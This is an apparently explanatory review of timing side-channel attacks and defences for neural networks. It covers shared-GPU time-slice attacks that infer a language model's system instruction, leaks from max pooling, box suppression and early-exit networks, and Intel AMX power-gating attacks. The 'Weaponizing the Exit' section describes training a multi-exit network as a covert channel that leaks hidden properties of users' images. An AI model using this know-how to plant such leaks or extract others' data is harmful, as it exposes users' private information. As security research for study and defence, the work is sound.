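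This instruction affected the running time because the model was a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, or experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The software in the experiment ran each chosen expert as separate work on the GPU. The instruction affected which experts the router chose, and therefore the amount of work, even when the rest of the prompt was identical. In one test, requests with the cautious instruction finished 82.6 ms sooner on average.

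In their largest test, Fu and colleagues identified the instruction correctly 94.17% of the time when the action had not been approved, compared with 50% by chance. They were still correct 88.82% of the time on tasks where both instructions led to the same answer.

The test conditions favored the attacker, who knew both possible instructions, the exact task and the order of the requests, and had profiled both versions on the same GPU. No third program was running. The result also depends on running the experts separately. The researchers found that vLLM, a common program for serving language models, launched the same 216 kernels at every step of generating text, but they did not test the attack on it.

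The observer also slowed the victim severely. In a test where the observer was right 97.92% of the time, the victim's requests took 4.71 times as long as usual. With a 1 ms pause between measurements, accuracy was 94.79% and requests took 2.96 times as long as usual. With a 5 ms pause, requests took only 1.52 times as long, but accuracy fell to 58.33%, little better than chance.

The slowdown would probably be noticeable in a system with deadlines. If the slowdowns were the same, a perception network that normally takes 15 ms would take 71 ms under continuous measurement and overrun its 50 ms period. With the 1 ms pause it would take 44 ms, leaving only 6 ms for other work. The slowdowns come from one language model and will differ on other hardware, but any observer that fills its own slices takes GPU time from the victim. Kim and colleagues do not report how much their observer slowed training.

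### Earlier attacks on GPUs

The first attacks on neural networks through a shared GPU used performance counters, which record hardware events such as memory accesses. According to Kim and colleagues, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2018) used them to infer the number of neurons in a small benchmark network. NVIDIA then restricted the counters to privileged users. In Leaky DNN, Wei and colleagues (2020) bypassed the restriction by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine. They inferred details of three networks that another virtual machine was training on the same GPU, and according to Mohammadi and colleagues, these included the types and order of the layers. Leaky DNN used the GPU's switches between programs to read the counters more often, but did not treat the length of each program's turn as the signal.

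Other attacks used the GPU's memory system. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a 2024 survey, describes one by Dutta and colleagues on a server whose GPUs were connected by NVIDIA's NVLink. The attacker recovered the number of neurons in a network running on another GPU by competing for that GPU's cache over the link.

*Veiled Pathways*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, reports channels outside the GPU's main processors. These use the units that encode and decode video and JPEG images, changes in the memory's clock frequency, and the link to the CPU. On a drone that compresses its camera feed on the GPU, the video units could leak information even if the perception network did not.

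### Three ways to share a GPU

Time slicing is the default, but NVIDIA offers two other ways for programs to share a GPU. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several CUDA programs run at the same time and can limit each one's share of the processors and memory. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into separate instances with their own processors and cache. NVIDIA introduced MIG on server GPUs with its 2020 Ampere generation.

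| Method | How programs run | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | In turns, each with the whole GPU | Everything, one after another |
| MPS | Together, with limits on processors and memory | Caches, memory bandwidth, scheduler and video units |
| MIG | In separate hardware instances | The link to the CPU and some address-translation hardware |

MPS removes the turns between CUDA programs, so an attacker can no longer time them with a waiting kernel. But programs that run together can compete for caches and memory bandwidth, which other attacks can exploit. Graphics programs remain outside MPS and still take turns with the rest. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues correctly identified which of 200 websites Chrome was displaying 93.56% of the time with MPS on and 92.11% of the time without it.

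MIG blocks the time-slice attack if the attacker and victim are in different instances. When Fu and colleagues placed an observer in a neighbouring instance, the observer detected no activity. The attack worked as before inside the victim's own instance.

MIG does not close every channel, however. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Zhang and colleagues found that instances on the A100 and H100 shared the last level of a small memory that stores recent address translations, and used it as a covert channel. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports a side channel across MIG's cache partitions, which Fu and colleagues say can identify the language model in use. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack on Grace Hopper, NVIDIA's closely coupled CPU and GPU. From a different MIG instance, the attack told ten GPU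 programs apart with 94% accuracy when those programs used memory that the CPU and GPU share.

Putting the victim on a different GPU isolates it further, but the two GPUs may still share main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed one GPU's reads from main memory while a language model on another GPU was writing to it. The reads stayed slow for as long as the model was generating text, which revealed the approximate length of its answer. When refusals were shorter than ordinary answers, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused, with up to 95.5% accuracy. The attack failed on about a third of new victim processes, and a common serving setup that wrote to memory only in bursts leaked too little to be useful.

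### Changing how the GPU takes turns

Kim and colleagues propose several defences but do not measure how well they work. The simplest is to block ordinary programs from using CUDA's precise timing functions, or to make the readings less precise. They expect attackers to find another clock, since the time slices would not change.

Another idea is to change the slice limit while programs are running, so that a kernel tuned to the old limit no longer crosses just one boundary. NVIDIA's vehicle software, DRIVE OS, already allows three limits, depending on a program's priority. An attacker could measure the new limit the same way as the old one, so the limit would have to change often.

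The researchers also suggest giving every application equal slices, which would make every measured turn look the same. This works only if the GPU stays idle when a network finishes its turn early, because the turns would still vary in length if it moved on to the next program. The defence would therefore waste some GPU time, just as CPU schedulers waste processor time when they reserve fixed periods for each task.

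Detection could add less overhead, but the usual detectors flag heavy cache or memory use, and the waiting kernel causes almost none. A detector would have to flag something else, such as a program that keeps launching tiny kernels of the same length.

NVIDIA told Kim and colleagues that such attacks are hard to eliminate without a large loss of performance. It advised customers with very sensitive data to use MIG or its confidential-computing features to separate untrusted programs. Neither is available on the desktop cards in the experiment.

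### Embedded GPUs in vehicles and drones

The Jetson Orin boards do not support MIG either, so Martín and colleagues tested Green Contexts, a newer CUDA feature that reserves some of the GPU's processors for each program but leaves memory shared. They ran one network at the fastest rate it could sustain, gradually increased the load from a second network, and counted how often the first one missed its deadline.

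On an A100, MIG kept missed deadlines close to zero for a medium-sized network, although a large one still missed some at high rates. On the Jetson Orin Nano, Green Contexts isolated the networks poorly. With both networks running, the board came close to its 20 W power limit, and the GPU's clock speed sometimes dropped to about half its maximum. On the Jetson Orin AGX, which has a higher power limit, isolation was nearly as good as with MIG.

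The experiment measured missed deadlines, not leaked information, but the two are related. On the Orin Nano, a program in its own partition could have detected the second network from the drop in clock speed alone. A network may also leak information while meeting every deadline. If another program slows it from 15 ms to 16 ms in a 50 ms period, it still meets its deadline, but CUDA's timer could easily measure the extra millisecond.

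No one appears to have published a timing attack on neural-network inference by a program sharing a Jetson or similar embedded GPU. A search of preprints for attacks on Jetson boards found only physical ones, though it could have missed work published elsewhere. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) identified common image-recognition networks on a Jetson Nano from the board's electromagnetic signals. *BarraCUDA* (2023), which needed an electromagnetic probe to steal weights, targeted the Jetson Nano and the Orin Nano. Both show that the GPU's activity depends on the network, but software on the board cannot measure these electromagnetic signals.

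The time-slice attack might also work on a Jetson. The slice settings in DRIVE OS show that GPU programs also take turns on NVIDIA's vehicle chips. Martín and colleagues found that inference times were noticeably steadier on the Jetson boards than on the A100, which would make a network's pattern easier to recognise. But an attacker would have to find the chip's slice limit, record the candidate networks on that chip and keep the observer from delaying the victim so much that it misses a deadline.

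The attacker's program would also need access to the GPU. A designer can deny access to a logging tool or radio driver with little downside, because neither needs a GPU. It is harder to deny access to a second vision program from an outside supplier, which needs the GPU for its normal work and could hide a waiting kernel among its other kernels.

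## Networks whose running time depends on the input

When a network does the same arithmetic for every input, its running time can be almost constant, and then it reveals almost nothing about the input. In October 2026 measurements on a Cortex-M33, a small Arm processor for microcontrollers, the running times of small dense control networks (those with only fully connected layers) varied by less than 24 nanoseconds. That is about two clock cycles on a chip running at 100 MHz. ScheduLeak's timing estimate on the rover was off by about 15 microseconds, more than 600 times as much, so an observer of that kind would see no difference.

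The running time of many larger networks varies more with the input. A library routine may run different code for different values, post-processing may have more output to handle, or the network may stop early when an input is easy.

An observer's ability to use this variation depends on what it can time. A co-resident program can measure how long the network occupies the processor. A client of an online service can measure how long the service takes to answer its requests, and if it can watch other clients' encrypted traffic, it can time the answers to their requests too. The company that runs the service can time every request.

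### A branch inside max pooling

Shukla, Alam and colleagues (*On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, 2022) traced one such leak to a few lines of PyTorch code. They called it Class Leakage because the running time depended on the class of the image, such as "cat" or "truck". The figures below come from the extended version, *Whispering MLaaS* (2023).

A max pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window of its input. The code goes through the window one value at a time and stores the largest so far, overwriting it whenever it finds a larger one. It writes four times if the window holds 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, but only once if the order is reversed, so the first case takes slightly longer even though the result is 4 in both. A layer has many windows, and images of the same class tend to produce similar patterns in them, so the total number of writes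 differs between classes.

Shukla and colleagues tested a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Pooling took almost a quarter of the network's running time. In 44 of the 45 pairs of classes, the class that caused more writes in the first pooling layer also took longer there. Average pooling, which has no input-dependent branch, leaked much less. Using the running time of the whole network, a statistical test could distinguish the two classes in 42 of the 45 pairs on one Intel processor and in 37 on another.

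The researchers then trained a second network to name the class from the running times. It was right 99.35% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, when they timed the victim from inside its own program and nothing else was running. But each guess required 50,000 runs of the victim, 500 on each of 100 images of the same class.

In a more realistic test, a spy program on the same server timed the victim's process from start to finish by watching the public list of running processes. The attack was right 91% of the time when four processes, including the victim, shared a core, and 83% of the time when eight did. The victim still processed the same image 1,000 times in a row for each measurement.

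Shukla and colleagues argue that a hospital might send large batches of images that all belong to one class. They also ran 2,000 different images per class, once each, and the average times still differed between classes. The difference between these averages is evidence of a real leak, but it does not let an attacker classify a single image. The researchers suggest that someone could reconstruct a Tesla's route from its leaked predictions, but they did not test a vehicle. A car's camera delivers a new image for every run, so the attacker would get only one noisy measurement of each.

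The leak also persisted under differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that the finished network reveals little about any single training record. This is unsurprising, because the method's privacy guarantee does not cover how long the network takes on a new input. Shukla and colleagues also claim that timing can reveal whether a set of images was in the training data. After they retrained the victim network with those images added, the accuracy of the class-naming attack fell from 99.25% to 82.32%. However, any retraining changes the weights and therefore the running times. Without a comparison network retrained on unrelated images, the drop shows only that the victim network had changed.

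Meta, which developed PyTorch, acknowledged the reported issue as valid in February 2022 and said the team might make changes. The experiments used PyTorch 1.9.1 on a CPU, so current versions may behave differently.

### How many boxes a detector has to sort

An object detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes around the same pedestrian. A step called non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. It first discards boxes with low confidence, keeps the most confident of those left, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats the last two steps with the remaining boxes.

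If none of the boxes overlap, the software has to compare every pair, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ boxes. Twenty boxes need 190 comparisons, and 200 need 19,900. Overlapping boxes need fewer because each deletion shortens the list. The convolutions may take the same time for every image, but this last step takes longer when the detector produces more boxes.

*The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023) used this variation to attack YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. The attacker was a client who submitted images and timed the suppression step, so the timing leaked information about the attacker's own requests, not another client's. The attacker tried to alter an image slightly so that the detector would miss an object. The detector returns only the final boxes, so an alteration that removes a few duplicates appears to have no effect, but the attacker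 can infer from the shorter running time that it helped. The resulting images were better disguised than those from an attack that used only the detector's answers. The paper also used timing to infer whether a set of images had been in the training data.

On a vehicle, a co-resident observer could use the same variation without submitting any inputs. If the suppression step ran on a shared CPU core, longer runs would suggest a more crowded scene. The observer would learn roughly how many candidates there were, but not what or where they were. A designer can limit the leak by capping the number of candidates. The cap may be useful anyway, because the worst-case execution time has to cover the most crowded scene the car will encounter.

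### Networks that stop early

Unlike max pooling and box sorting, which leak by accident, adaptive networks are designed to vary their running time. A multi-exit network has extra classifiers, called exits, between its layers. If the first exit assigns one class a probability above a threshold, the network returns that class and skips the remaining layers. Other adaptive designs skip individual layers or pass only the harder images on to a larger model.

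*Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2024) tests six of these networks. The attacker uses the same online service as the victim and shares a local network with them. The service encrypts its traffic, but the attacker can see when the victim's request leaves and when the answer comes back. The attacker first submits labelled images and records how long each one takes. A statistical method then sorts the times into clusters, which often correspond to exits, and a small neural network predicts an image's class from its time.

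The results depend heavily on whether they cover all the images or only the most revealing cluster.

| Network and task | Random guess | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy in the most revealing cluster | Share of images in that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockDrop, ten kinds of object | 10% | 25.93% | 98.94% | 4.80% |
| RANet, benign or malignant mole | 50% | 72.26% | 95.05% | 23.35% |
| Branchy-AlexNet, benign or malignant mole | 50% | 70.37% | 82.61% | 27.33% |
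| SDNet, three age groups | 33.33% | 43.21% | 94.29% | 5.42% |
| AlexNet (not adaptive), benign or malignant mole | 50% | 46.76% | 46.76% | 100% |

Akinsanya and Brennan emphasise the BlockDrop result, which is 9.89 times better than chance. That result applies to about one image in twenty, and on the rest the attacker does well only compared with a 10% baseline. Choosing the best cluster after seeing the results can also make an attack look more effective than it is. On a related dataset, BlockDrop had a cluster with 100% accuracy that contained 0.04% of the images.

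The RANet result is more worrying because it covers nearly a quarter of the images. Benign moles were easier than malignant ones for all four multi-exit and cascade networks, so a fast answer usually meant a benign mole. A fast answer would therefore have revealed more about a patient than a slow one. For the three ordinary networks in the study, guesses based on timing were close to chance, which suggests that the adaptive design caused the leak.

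The attack also worked over the internet, with the server about 700 miles away. For RANet, the most revealing cluster held 23.46% of the images, and the attacker classified 86.49% of them correctly. To build the attacker's reference data, the researchers averaged ten measurements of each image over the internet and five on the local network. A victim would normally send an image only once, so a single measurement may be noisier than those figures imply.

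A strict exit threshold lets only images that look very typical of their class leave early, so an early exit reveals more, but about fewer people. When Akinsanya and Brennan relaxed the threshold of Branchy-AlexNet on the age task, 46% of images left in the fastest cluster, and the attacker guessed the age group correctly for only 37% of them, barely above chance. The relaxed threshold also made the network faster but lowered its accuracy from 74.81% to 73.33%.

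### Sending a private property to a chosen exit

In these experiments, the attacker could learn only what the exits happened to reveal. *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that whoever supplies the network can choose what its running time reveals. The attacker in this paper is a cloud provider that supplies both the model and the computers that run it. Contracts or hardware protection prevent the provider from reading the customer's images or the network's intermediate results and answers, but the provider can still time each request.

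Before offering the model, the provider picks an exit and a property, such as whether a photograph shows a child. It then trains the network so that images with the property usually leave at that exit and other images usually leave elsewhere. The property can be unrelated to the network's official task.

The training targets the network's confidence, because a multi-exit network stops early only when its confidence passes a threshold, here 0.9. Normally, the training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and all the others 0. Label smoothing, a common technique for avoiding overconfidence, moves a portion $\epsilon$ of that probability to the other classes. With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.6$, the correct class gets 0.4 and the other nine get about 0.067 each. A network that learned this label perfectly would still pick the right class, but with only 40% confidence, which is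 far too low for it to stop early.

At the chosen exit, the provider uses ordinary labels for images with the property and smoothed labels for the rest. At every earlier exit it does the opposite, so that images with the property carry on. A second term in the training objective widens the gap:

$$L = L_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(H, z)$$

Here $L_{\text{smooth}}$ measures how far the exit's answers are from the labels just described, $z$ is 1 for images with the property and 0 for others, and $H$ is the entropy of the exit's answer, which is high when the network is unsure. Training minimizes $L$, which pushes the covariance below zero and so makes the network surer about images with the property than about others. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the covariance counts relative to $L_{\text{smooth}}$. At the earlier exits, the provider swaps the values of $z$.

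Both parts of the training are necessary. When Tian and colleagues left out the part that keeps images from leaving at earlier exits, fewer than 1% of images with the property reached the chosen exit. When they left out the part for the chosen exit, precision on one face-recognition task fell from 96% to 46% because too many images without the property also left there.

### How much the provider learns

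Tian and colleagues tested ten properties on four image datasets. Across all ten, precision averaged 78.84%, recall 71.00% and the F1 score 0.73. The best baseline, which looked for the same properties in the exits of an unaltered network, had an average F1 score of 0.25. The table gives five of the results, based on running times measured on a GPU.

| Official task | Hidden property | Share of images with the property | Precision | Recall |
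|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise one of 50 people | White man | 14.50% | 95.81% | 79.34% |
| Recognise one of 50 people | Young man | 13.60% | 92.86% | 80.68% |
| Classify race | Child | 16.41% | 95.89% | 61.10% |
| Benign or malignant breast tissue | Adenosis | 6.58% | 42.40% | 53.09% |
| Benign or malignant breast tissue | Fibroadenoma | 11.40% | 44.91% | 77.95% |

The face-recognition results probably overstate performance on photographs of strangers, because the training and test images showed the same 50 people and the network could learn which of them were white men. The race-classification task does not depend on recognising particular people, so its result for children is a better guide. In that task, the provider missed about four in ten children but was rarely wrong about the ones it flagged.

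That precision also depends on how common the property is. The figures imply that about 0.5% of images without children reached the chosen exit. If only 2% of a service's images showed children, the same error rates would give a precision of about 71%. For the tissue images, most of the provider's guesses were wrong even in the published test. Recognising adenosis and fibroadenoma, which are specific diagnoses, is harder than the official task of separating benign from malignant tissue.

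A customer who checked only accuracy would probably notice nothing, because accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points and rose by about two for face recognition. Speed was more revealing in a few cases. The altered tissue classifiers' speed advantage over the full network fell from 3.17 times to 2.62 times for adenosis and from 2.89 times to 2.18 times for fibroadenoma. But a customer would need an unaltered version for comparison to know that something was wrong.

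The provider can also track several properties at once by giving each its own exit. With three groups defined by race and sex, precision stayed above 83% and recall above 60%. The attack was weaker but still worked when the provider supplied only the main body of the network and customers added their own exits, with precision above 64% and recall above 54% in both tests.

This attack is closer to a covert channel than the earlier ones, because the attacker has altered the program that leaks. It resembles the earlier example of a supplier's planted code, except that the signal is in the network's weights and there is no suspicious code to find. A car maker that buys a multi-exit network from one supplier and a logging tool from another could face the same risk if the suppliers colluded and the logging tool timed the network. Tian and colleagues tested only a provider timing its own servers.

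### Reading the exit from outside an enclave

The attack depends on telling the exits apart by time. Tian and colleagues measured the exit times on a GPU and inside a trusted enclave, Intel SGX, on a rented cloud server. An enclave stops the provider from reading the network's memory, but the provider can still see when a request goes in and when the answer comes out. The table gives the average times for VGG-16 with six exits, one of the three networks they tested.

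| Exit | Inside the SGX enclave | On a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.27 ms | 0.41 ms |
| Second | 4.54 ms | 0.73 ms |
| Third | 6.79 ms | 1.02 ms |
| Fourth | 9.59 ms | 1.33 ms |
| Fifth | 16.15 ms | 1.68 ms |
| Sixth | 18.37 ms | 1.96 ms |

The times for each exit typically varied by only a few hundredths of a millisecond, far less than the gaps between exits. For all three networks, the provider identified the exit correctly at least 99.8% of the time in the enclave and at least 99.2% of the time on the GPU. The attack was slightly easier in the enclave because the networks ran more slowly on its CPU, which widened the gaps. Across the three networks, the narrowest gap was 1.04 ms in the enclave and 0.26 ms on the GPU.

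The provider almost always identified the exit correctly, so measurement errors barely affected the final results. On the GPU, using measured running times instead of the true exits changed precision, recall and F1 by less than 1.6 percentage points in every test. Tian and colleagues report that the complete attack did just as well in the enclave, but the paper's detailed results come from the GPU.

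A provider has an advantage over a co-resident spy here, because it controls what else runs on the machine and can keep other work to a minimum. The attack would be harder if the service ran requests from several customers as one batch, since the time would then reflect the whole batch.

### Removing the variation with constant-time code

Constant-time code removes the cause of this kind of leak. Cryptographic programmers have used it for decades to keep keys from affecting how long a program takes. For max pooling, Shukla and colleagues replaced the branch with a fixed series of steps. The code now puts the current value and the largest so far in a two-element list, picks the larger, and writes the result even if it hasn't changed. The attack's accuracy fell from 99.35% to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Each inference took 1 to 2 ms longer and gave the same answer.

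Timing still varied enough for the statistical test to separate 7 of the 45 class pairs by the time spent in one pooling layer and 14 by the time spent in the other. Shukla and colleagues count anything below half of the pairs as random, but a test this strict should almost never separate two classes with identical timing. They warn that other operations still leak, though these leaks would be harder to exploit, and that newer attacks can work even against constant-time code.

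Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, apply constant-time programming to activation functions, which a program may run thousands of times per inference. An ordinary implementation may return early for very large inputs or use different formulas for different ranges, so its running time can depend on the input. An attacker who can time the functions may learn which ones the network uses and something about the values passing through it.

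The method starts with tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. A standard maths library may take a varying number of steps to compute it. Tyvodar and colleagues instead use a fixed formula, equivalent to this one:

$$\tanh(x) \approx \frac{x\,(135135 + 17325x^2 + 378x^4 + x^6)}{135135 + 62370x^2 + 3150x^4 + 28x^6}$$

For $x = 1$, this gives 0.761594, which matches the true value to six decimal places. The processor does the same additions and multiplications, and one division, for any $x$. Three other common functions (sigmoid, GELU and Swish) can reuse the formula. Sigmoid, for example, is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + \tanh(x/2))$.

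The formula for tanh becomes inaccurate for large inputs, where the result should level off at 1 or −1. The code always computes both the formula and the limit. It checks whether the input is too large, turns the result into a mask of 32 ones or 32 zeros, and combines the mask with both values to keep only the correct one. The code runs the same instructions whatever the result of the check, so the result does not affect the running time. The programmers then add dummy arithmetic to the simpler functions until all the functions take equally long.

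On a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, ReLU, sigmoid and tanh each took 88 clock cycles for every input the researchers tried. In a version that also covered GELU and Swish, all five functions took 108 cycles for inputs from −500 to 500. Making the running times equal slows ReLU the most, because ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero. For the other functions, the fixed formulas are faster than the standard library's versions.

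Compilers can undo this work. Tyvodar and colleagues found that ordinary conditional expressions compiled to constant-time instructions for ReLU but not for the limits of the other functions. Unoptimised debugging builds were unreliable, and optimising a whole program at once might bring the branches back. A developer therefore has to measure the finished program on the actual chip. The method also covers only activation functions, so a network that uses it could still leak through its pooling layers or exits.

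### Why random delays give weaker protection

Adding a random delay is simpler than rewriting the code. Tyvodar and colleagues tested an earlier defence of this kind for activation functions and could still identify the function by comparing its running times with those recorded for known functions. A network uses the same activation function in the same place on every run, so an attacker can collect many measurements and average out the delays. If the delays have a standard deviation of 5 ms, averaging 25 runs reduces it to 1 ms.

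Averaging is less useful to an attacker when the secret changes on every run. A customer may send a photograph only once, so the provider gets one measurement of it. Tian and colleagues tried two random defences on one altered network. In the first, when the network's confidence in an image passes the threshold, the image exits with a certain probability and otherwise continues through the network. In the second, which they only simulated, the network does a random amount of extra work before it answers. Both defences lowered the attack's F1 score but slowed the network, and stronger protection further reduced the benefit of early exits.

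They also suggest retraining the network on trusted data or inspecting its weights before use, but did not test either. A customer could send labelled test images through the network and compare the exits that different groups of images take. This would reveal an altered network only if the customer checked the right property.

### Padding a short run

Padding makes every run last as long as the longest one. In the 50 ms example, the perception network could make an 8 ms run look like a 15 ms one by waiting another 7 ms, but whether this works depends on how it waits.

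| What the network does after 8 ms | Answer arrives after | Observer's response times |
|---|---|---|
| Returns its answer and stops | 8 ms | 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 ms |
| Sleeps, then returns its answer at 15 ms | 15 ms | 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 ms |
| Keeps the core busy, then returns its answer at 15 ms | 15 ms | 17, 2, 2, 7, 2 ms |

If the network sleeps, the scheduler gives the core to the observer at 8 ms, and the observer's first job finishes after 10 ms, just as it did without padding. Sleeping therefore hides the short run from a client who sees only when answers arrive, but not from a program on the same core. If the network instead keeps the core busy, it produces the same pattern as a full 15 ms run, which hides the short run from both.

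The padding must bring the network's own processor time up to 15 ms, not counting interruptions. Suppose a higher-priority task interrupts the network for 3 ms. A full 15 ms run then ends after 18 ms, but a short run that stays busy only until 15 ms have passed on the clock ends 3 ms earlier, so the observer could again tell the two apart.

Padding the running time with an empty loop leaves a different trace in the cache from running a real layer. Running the remaining layers and discarding their result would be safer against an attacker who also watches the cache. If the network runs on a GPU, the padding would have to run there too, because a program that times the GPU's turns could detect that the network's turn ended early even if the CPU was still busy.

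### When the time is already in the budget

In the example, padding an 8 ms run to 15 ms takes up 7 ms of every 50, or 14% of the core's time. A designer of a hard real-time system may already have reserved that time. The response-time equation already uses 15 ms for every run of the network, so padding doesn't change its inputs, and every task that passed the check still passes.

Padding still uses extra power, because a core that would have been idle for those 7 ms is now busy. If a busy core draws 1 watt more than an idle one, padding every run adds 0.14 watts on average, and a drone has to carry the battery capacity to supply it. Padding also takes up time that isn't reserved for any task but that the system could often use, for instance to compress logs or to run at a lower clock speed. With the observer using 10% of the core, padding leaves 60% of every cycle free, compared with up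 to 74% without it.

Padding every run also removes much of the reason for having early exits, since the designer might as well run the full network each time and get its more accurate answer. To let the car react sooner, the network could instead pass its answer to the path planner after 8 ms and then keep the core busy. But if the planner runs on another core and starts as soon as the answer arrives, a program on that core could infer from the planner's timing which exit the network took.

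Online services usually plan for average demand, so they have no such reserve. In Tian and colleagues' enclave, an image that left VGG-16 at the first exit took 2.27 ms. Padding that to 18.37 ms, the time for the last exit, would make the image take about eight times as long, so the provider would need more servers for the same number of customers.

A compromise is to round running times up to a few fixed levels. Six exits can reveal at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits about each image, while two levels can reveal at most one bit. Rounding wastes less time than full padding, and it would blur the accidental differences that Akinsanya and Brennan found. It gives little protection against an altered network, because a provider who wants to know whether a photograph shows a child needs only one bit. If the exit chosen for those photographs rounds to one level and most other images round to the other,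 the attack still works almost as well.

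## AI accelerators whose speed depends on recent use or on the data

On some AI accelerators, the same instruction can take different amounts of time, which breaks an assumption behind constant-time code. Three studies led by researchers at North Carolina State University (NC State) found that the speed of a matrix multiplication can depend on how recently the core last did one, or on how many of the numbers are zero. Software that runs the same instructions for every input can therefore still leak information through its timing.

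### A matrix unit that powers down

Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) are a matrix unit inside each core of its recent Xeon server processors. The unit can do up to 1,024 multiplications of 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. When the unit is idle, the processor cuts power to parts of it to save energy, which is called power gating. The next multiplication is then delayed until those parts have power again.

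Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, measured that wait. A multiplication took about 50 clock cycles if the unit had just been used. After increasingly long idle periods, it took about 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles (the last is roughly 10 microseconds). The five levels did not depend on the numbers multiplied, and they remained when the researchers fixed the processor's clock frequency. The chip's power draw also fell in steps, from 142.08 to 138.49 watts. Intel had not documented this behaviour, but later confirmed the findings.

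A program can therefore time one of its own AMX multiplications to learn whether another program on the same core has recently used AMX. If the multiplication is fast, the unit was still warm. Measuring also warms the unit, so the attacker has to let it cool before measuring again.

### How a cold unit reveals training data

On its own, this shows only that some program used the matrix unit. It reveals more when a model does different amounts of matrix work for different inputs, as a multi-exit network does. Networks tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so a multi-exit network tends to stop early for them. This makes membership inference possible:

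1. The attacker submits the record to the model, which runs on the same core as the attacker's program.
2. If the model is confident, it exits early and stops using AMX, and the unit starts to power down.
3. The attacker's program gets the core and times one AMX multiplication.
4. A slow multiplication suggests an early exit, and so a record from the training data.

The attacker doesn't need to see the model's answer or its confidence. Padding the early exit with no-op instructions doesn't prevent the attack, because the unit still cools while they run.

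Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this attack on a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network had 24 layers and could exit after the twelfth. The attack was 81% accurate at determining whether a sentence was in the training data. It identified 78% of the training sentences and wrongly flagged 16% of the others.

The paper gives no baseline for this result. The 81% is the average of the success rates on the two groups (78% and 84%), which equals the accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on such a test. But the precision would then be 83%, and the paper reports 89%. A precision of 89% would require about 62% of the test sentences to come from the training data, and a program that always answered "yes" would then be right 62% of the time. The reported 81% is 31 percentage points above the first baseline and about 19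 above the second.

It would also produce many false alarms if few of the attacker's records were in the training data. If only 1 in 100 were, fewer than 5% of the flagged records would actually be from the training data.

In a follow-up article, *GATEBLEED* (2026), Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues describe the 81% as an upper bound for their set-up. They also label the model "billion-param", but a Transformer with the dimensions in the 2025 paper has only about 9 million weights in its layers. The type of model also differs between the two articles. In the follow-up, the attack infers membership from which of two sub-networks handled the sentence, rather than from an early exit.

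### Exits and experts

The attack inferred which path a model had taken much more accurately than what was in its training data. The table gives the results from the 2025 paper. For each result, guessing between two equally common answers would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | What the attacker inferred | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with an early exit | Whether it exited early | 100% |
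| Six-layer image network with an early exit | Whether it exited early | 99.72% |
| Two experts, at least 8 layers apart in depth | Which expert ran | 100% |
| Two experts, 5 layers apart | Which expert ran | 90% |
| Two experts, 3 layers apart | Which expert ran | 69% |
| Two experts, 2 layers apart | Which expert ran | 46% |

The image network classified handwritten digits, and its two paths took almost the same time, so an attacker who measured only how long the answer took would have learned nothing. The follow-up also claims 99% accuracy in identifying whether an input was in this network's training data, but gives no separate error rates for this network. The claim deserves caution because a good digit classifier is usually confident about digits outside its training data too, and would also exit early for those.

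The last four rows concern a mixture of experts in which a router sent each input to one of two Transformers. The deeper Transformer kept AMX busy for longer. When their depths differed by two layers or fewer, the attack did no better than guessing, so it should fail on a model whose experts are all the same size.

Kalyanapu and colleagues also searched popular machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, and found more than a dozen places where a decision inside the model determines whether or how long AMX runs. They built working attacks for only some of these places. They note in the follow-up that such a pattern is necessary for the attack but not sufficient.

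### On the same core and over a network

In all of these attacks on models, the attacker's program ran on the same core as the victim. The 2025 paper also contains a network experiment, which used AMX to carry data out of a Spectre attack. Spectre makes a processor briefly run code that it should not run, and the attacker then needs some way to read the result. In this experiment, the secret bit determined whether the server used AMX, and a client one network hop away timed the server's next response. The client received about one bit every 15 seconds. The experiment involved no neural network, so it does not show that the membership attack works remotely.

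The researchers suggest that a remote membership attack is possible. On the server, the time for a full Transformer run differed by about 500,000 cycles between training sentences and others. Response times over their one-hop connection had a standard deviation of about 30,000 cycles, so a gap that large should be detectable. But they don't report how accurately the attack identifies training sentences over a network. Akinsanya and Brennan had already shown that an unpadded early exit would also produce a large gap on any hardware, so a remote attacker might not need the power-gating effect.

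### Keeping the unit warm, or always cold

The delay reveals nothing if the unit is always in the same power state when a program starts using it. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured the overhead this would add.

| Fix | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the unit fully on | Up to 12% | None |
| Hold it at the first power-saving level | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold it at the second level | 5% | 11.1% |
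| Keep it off between operations | None | 35% |
| Reset it when the core switches programs, under 10 times a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| The same reset, about 1,000 times a second | 11.6% | 30% |

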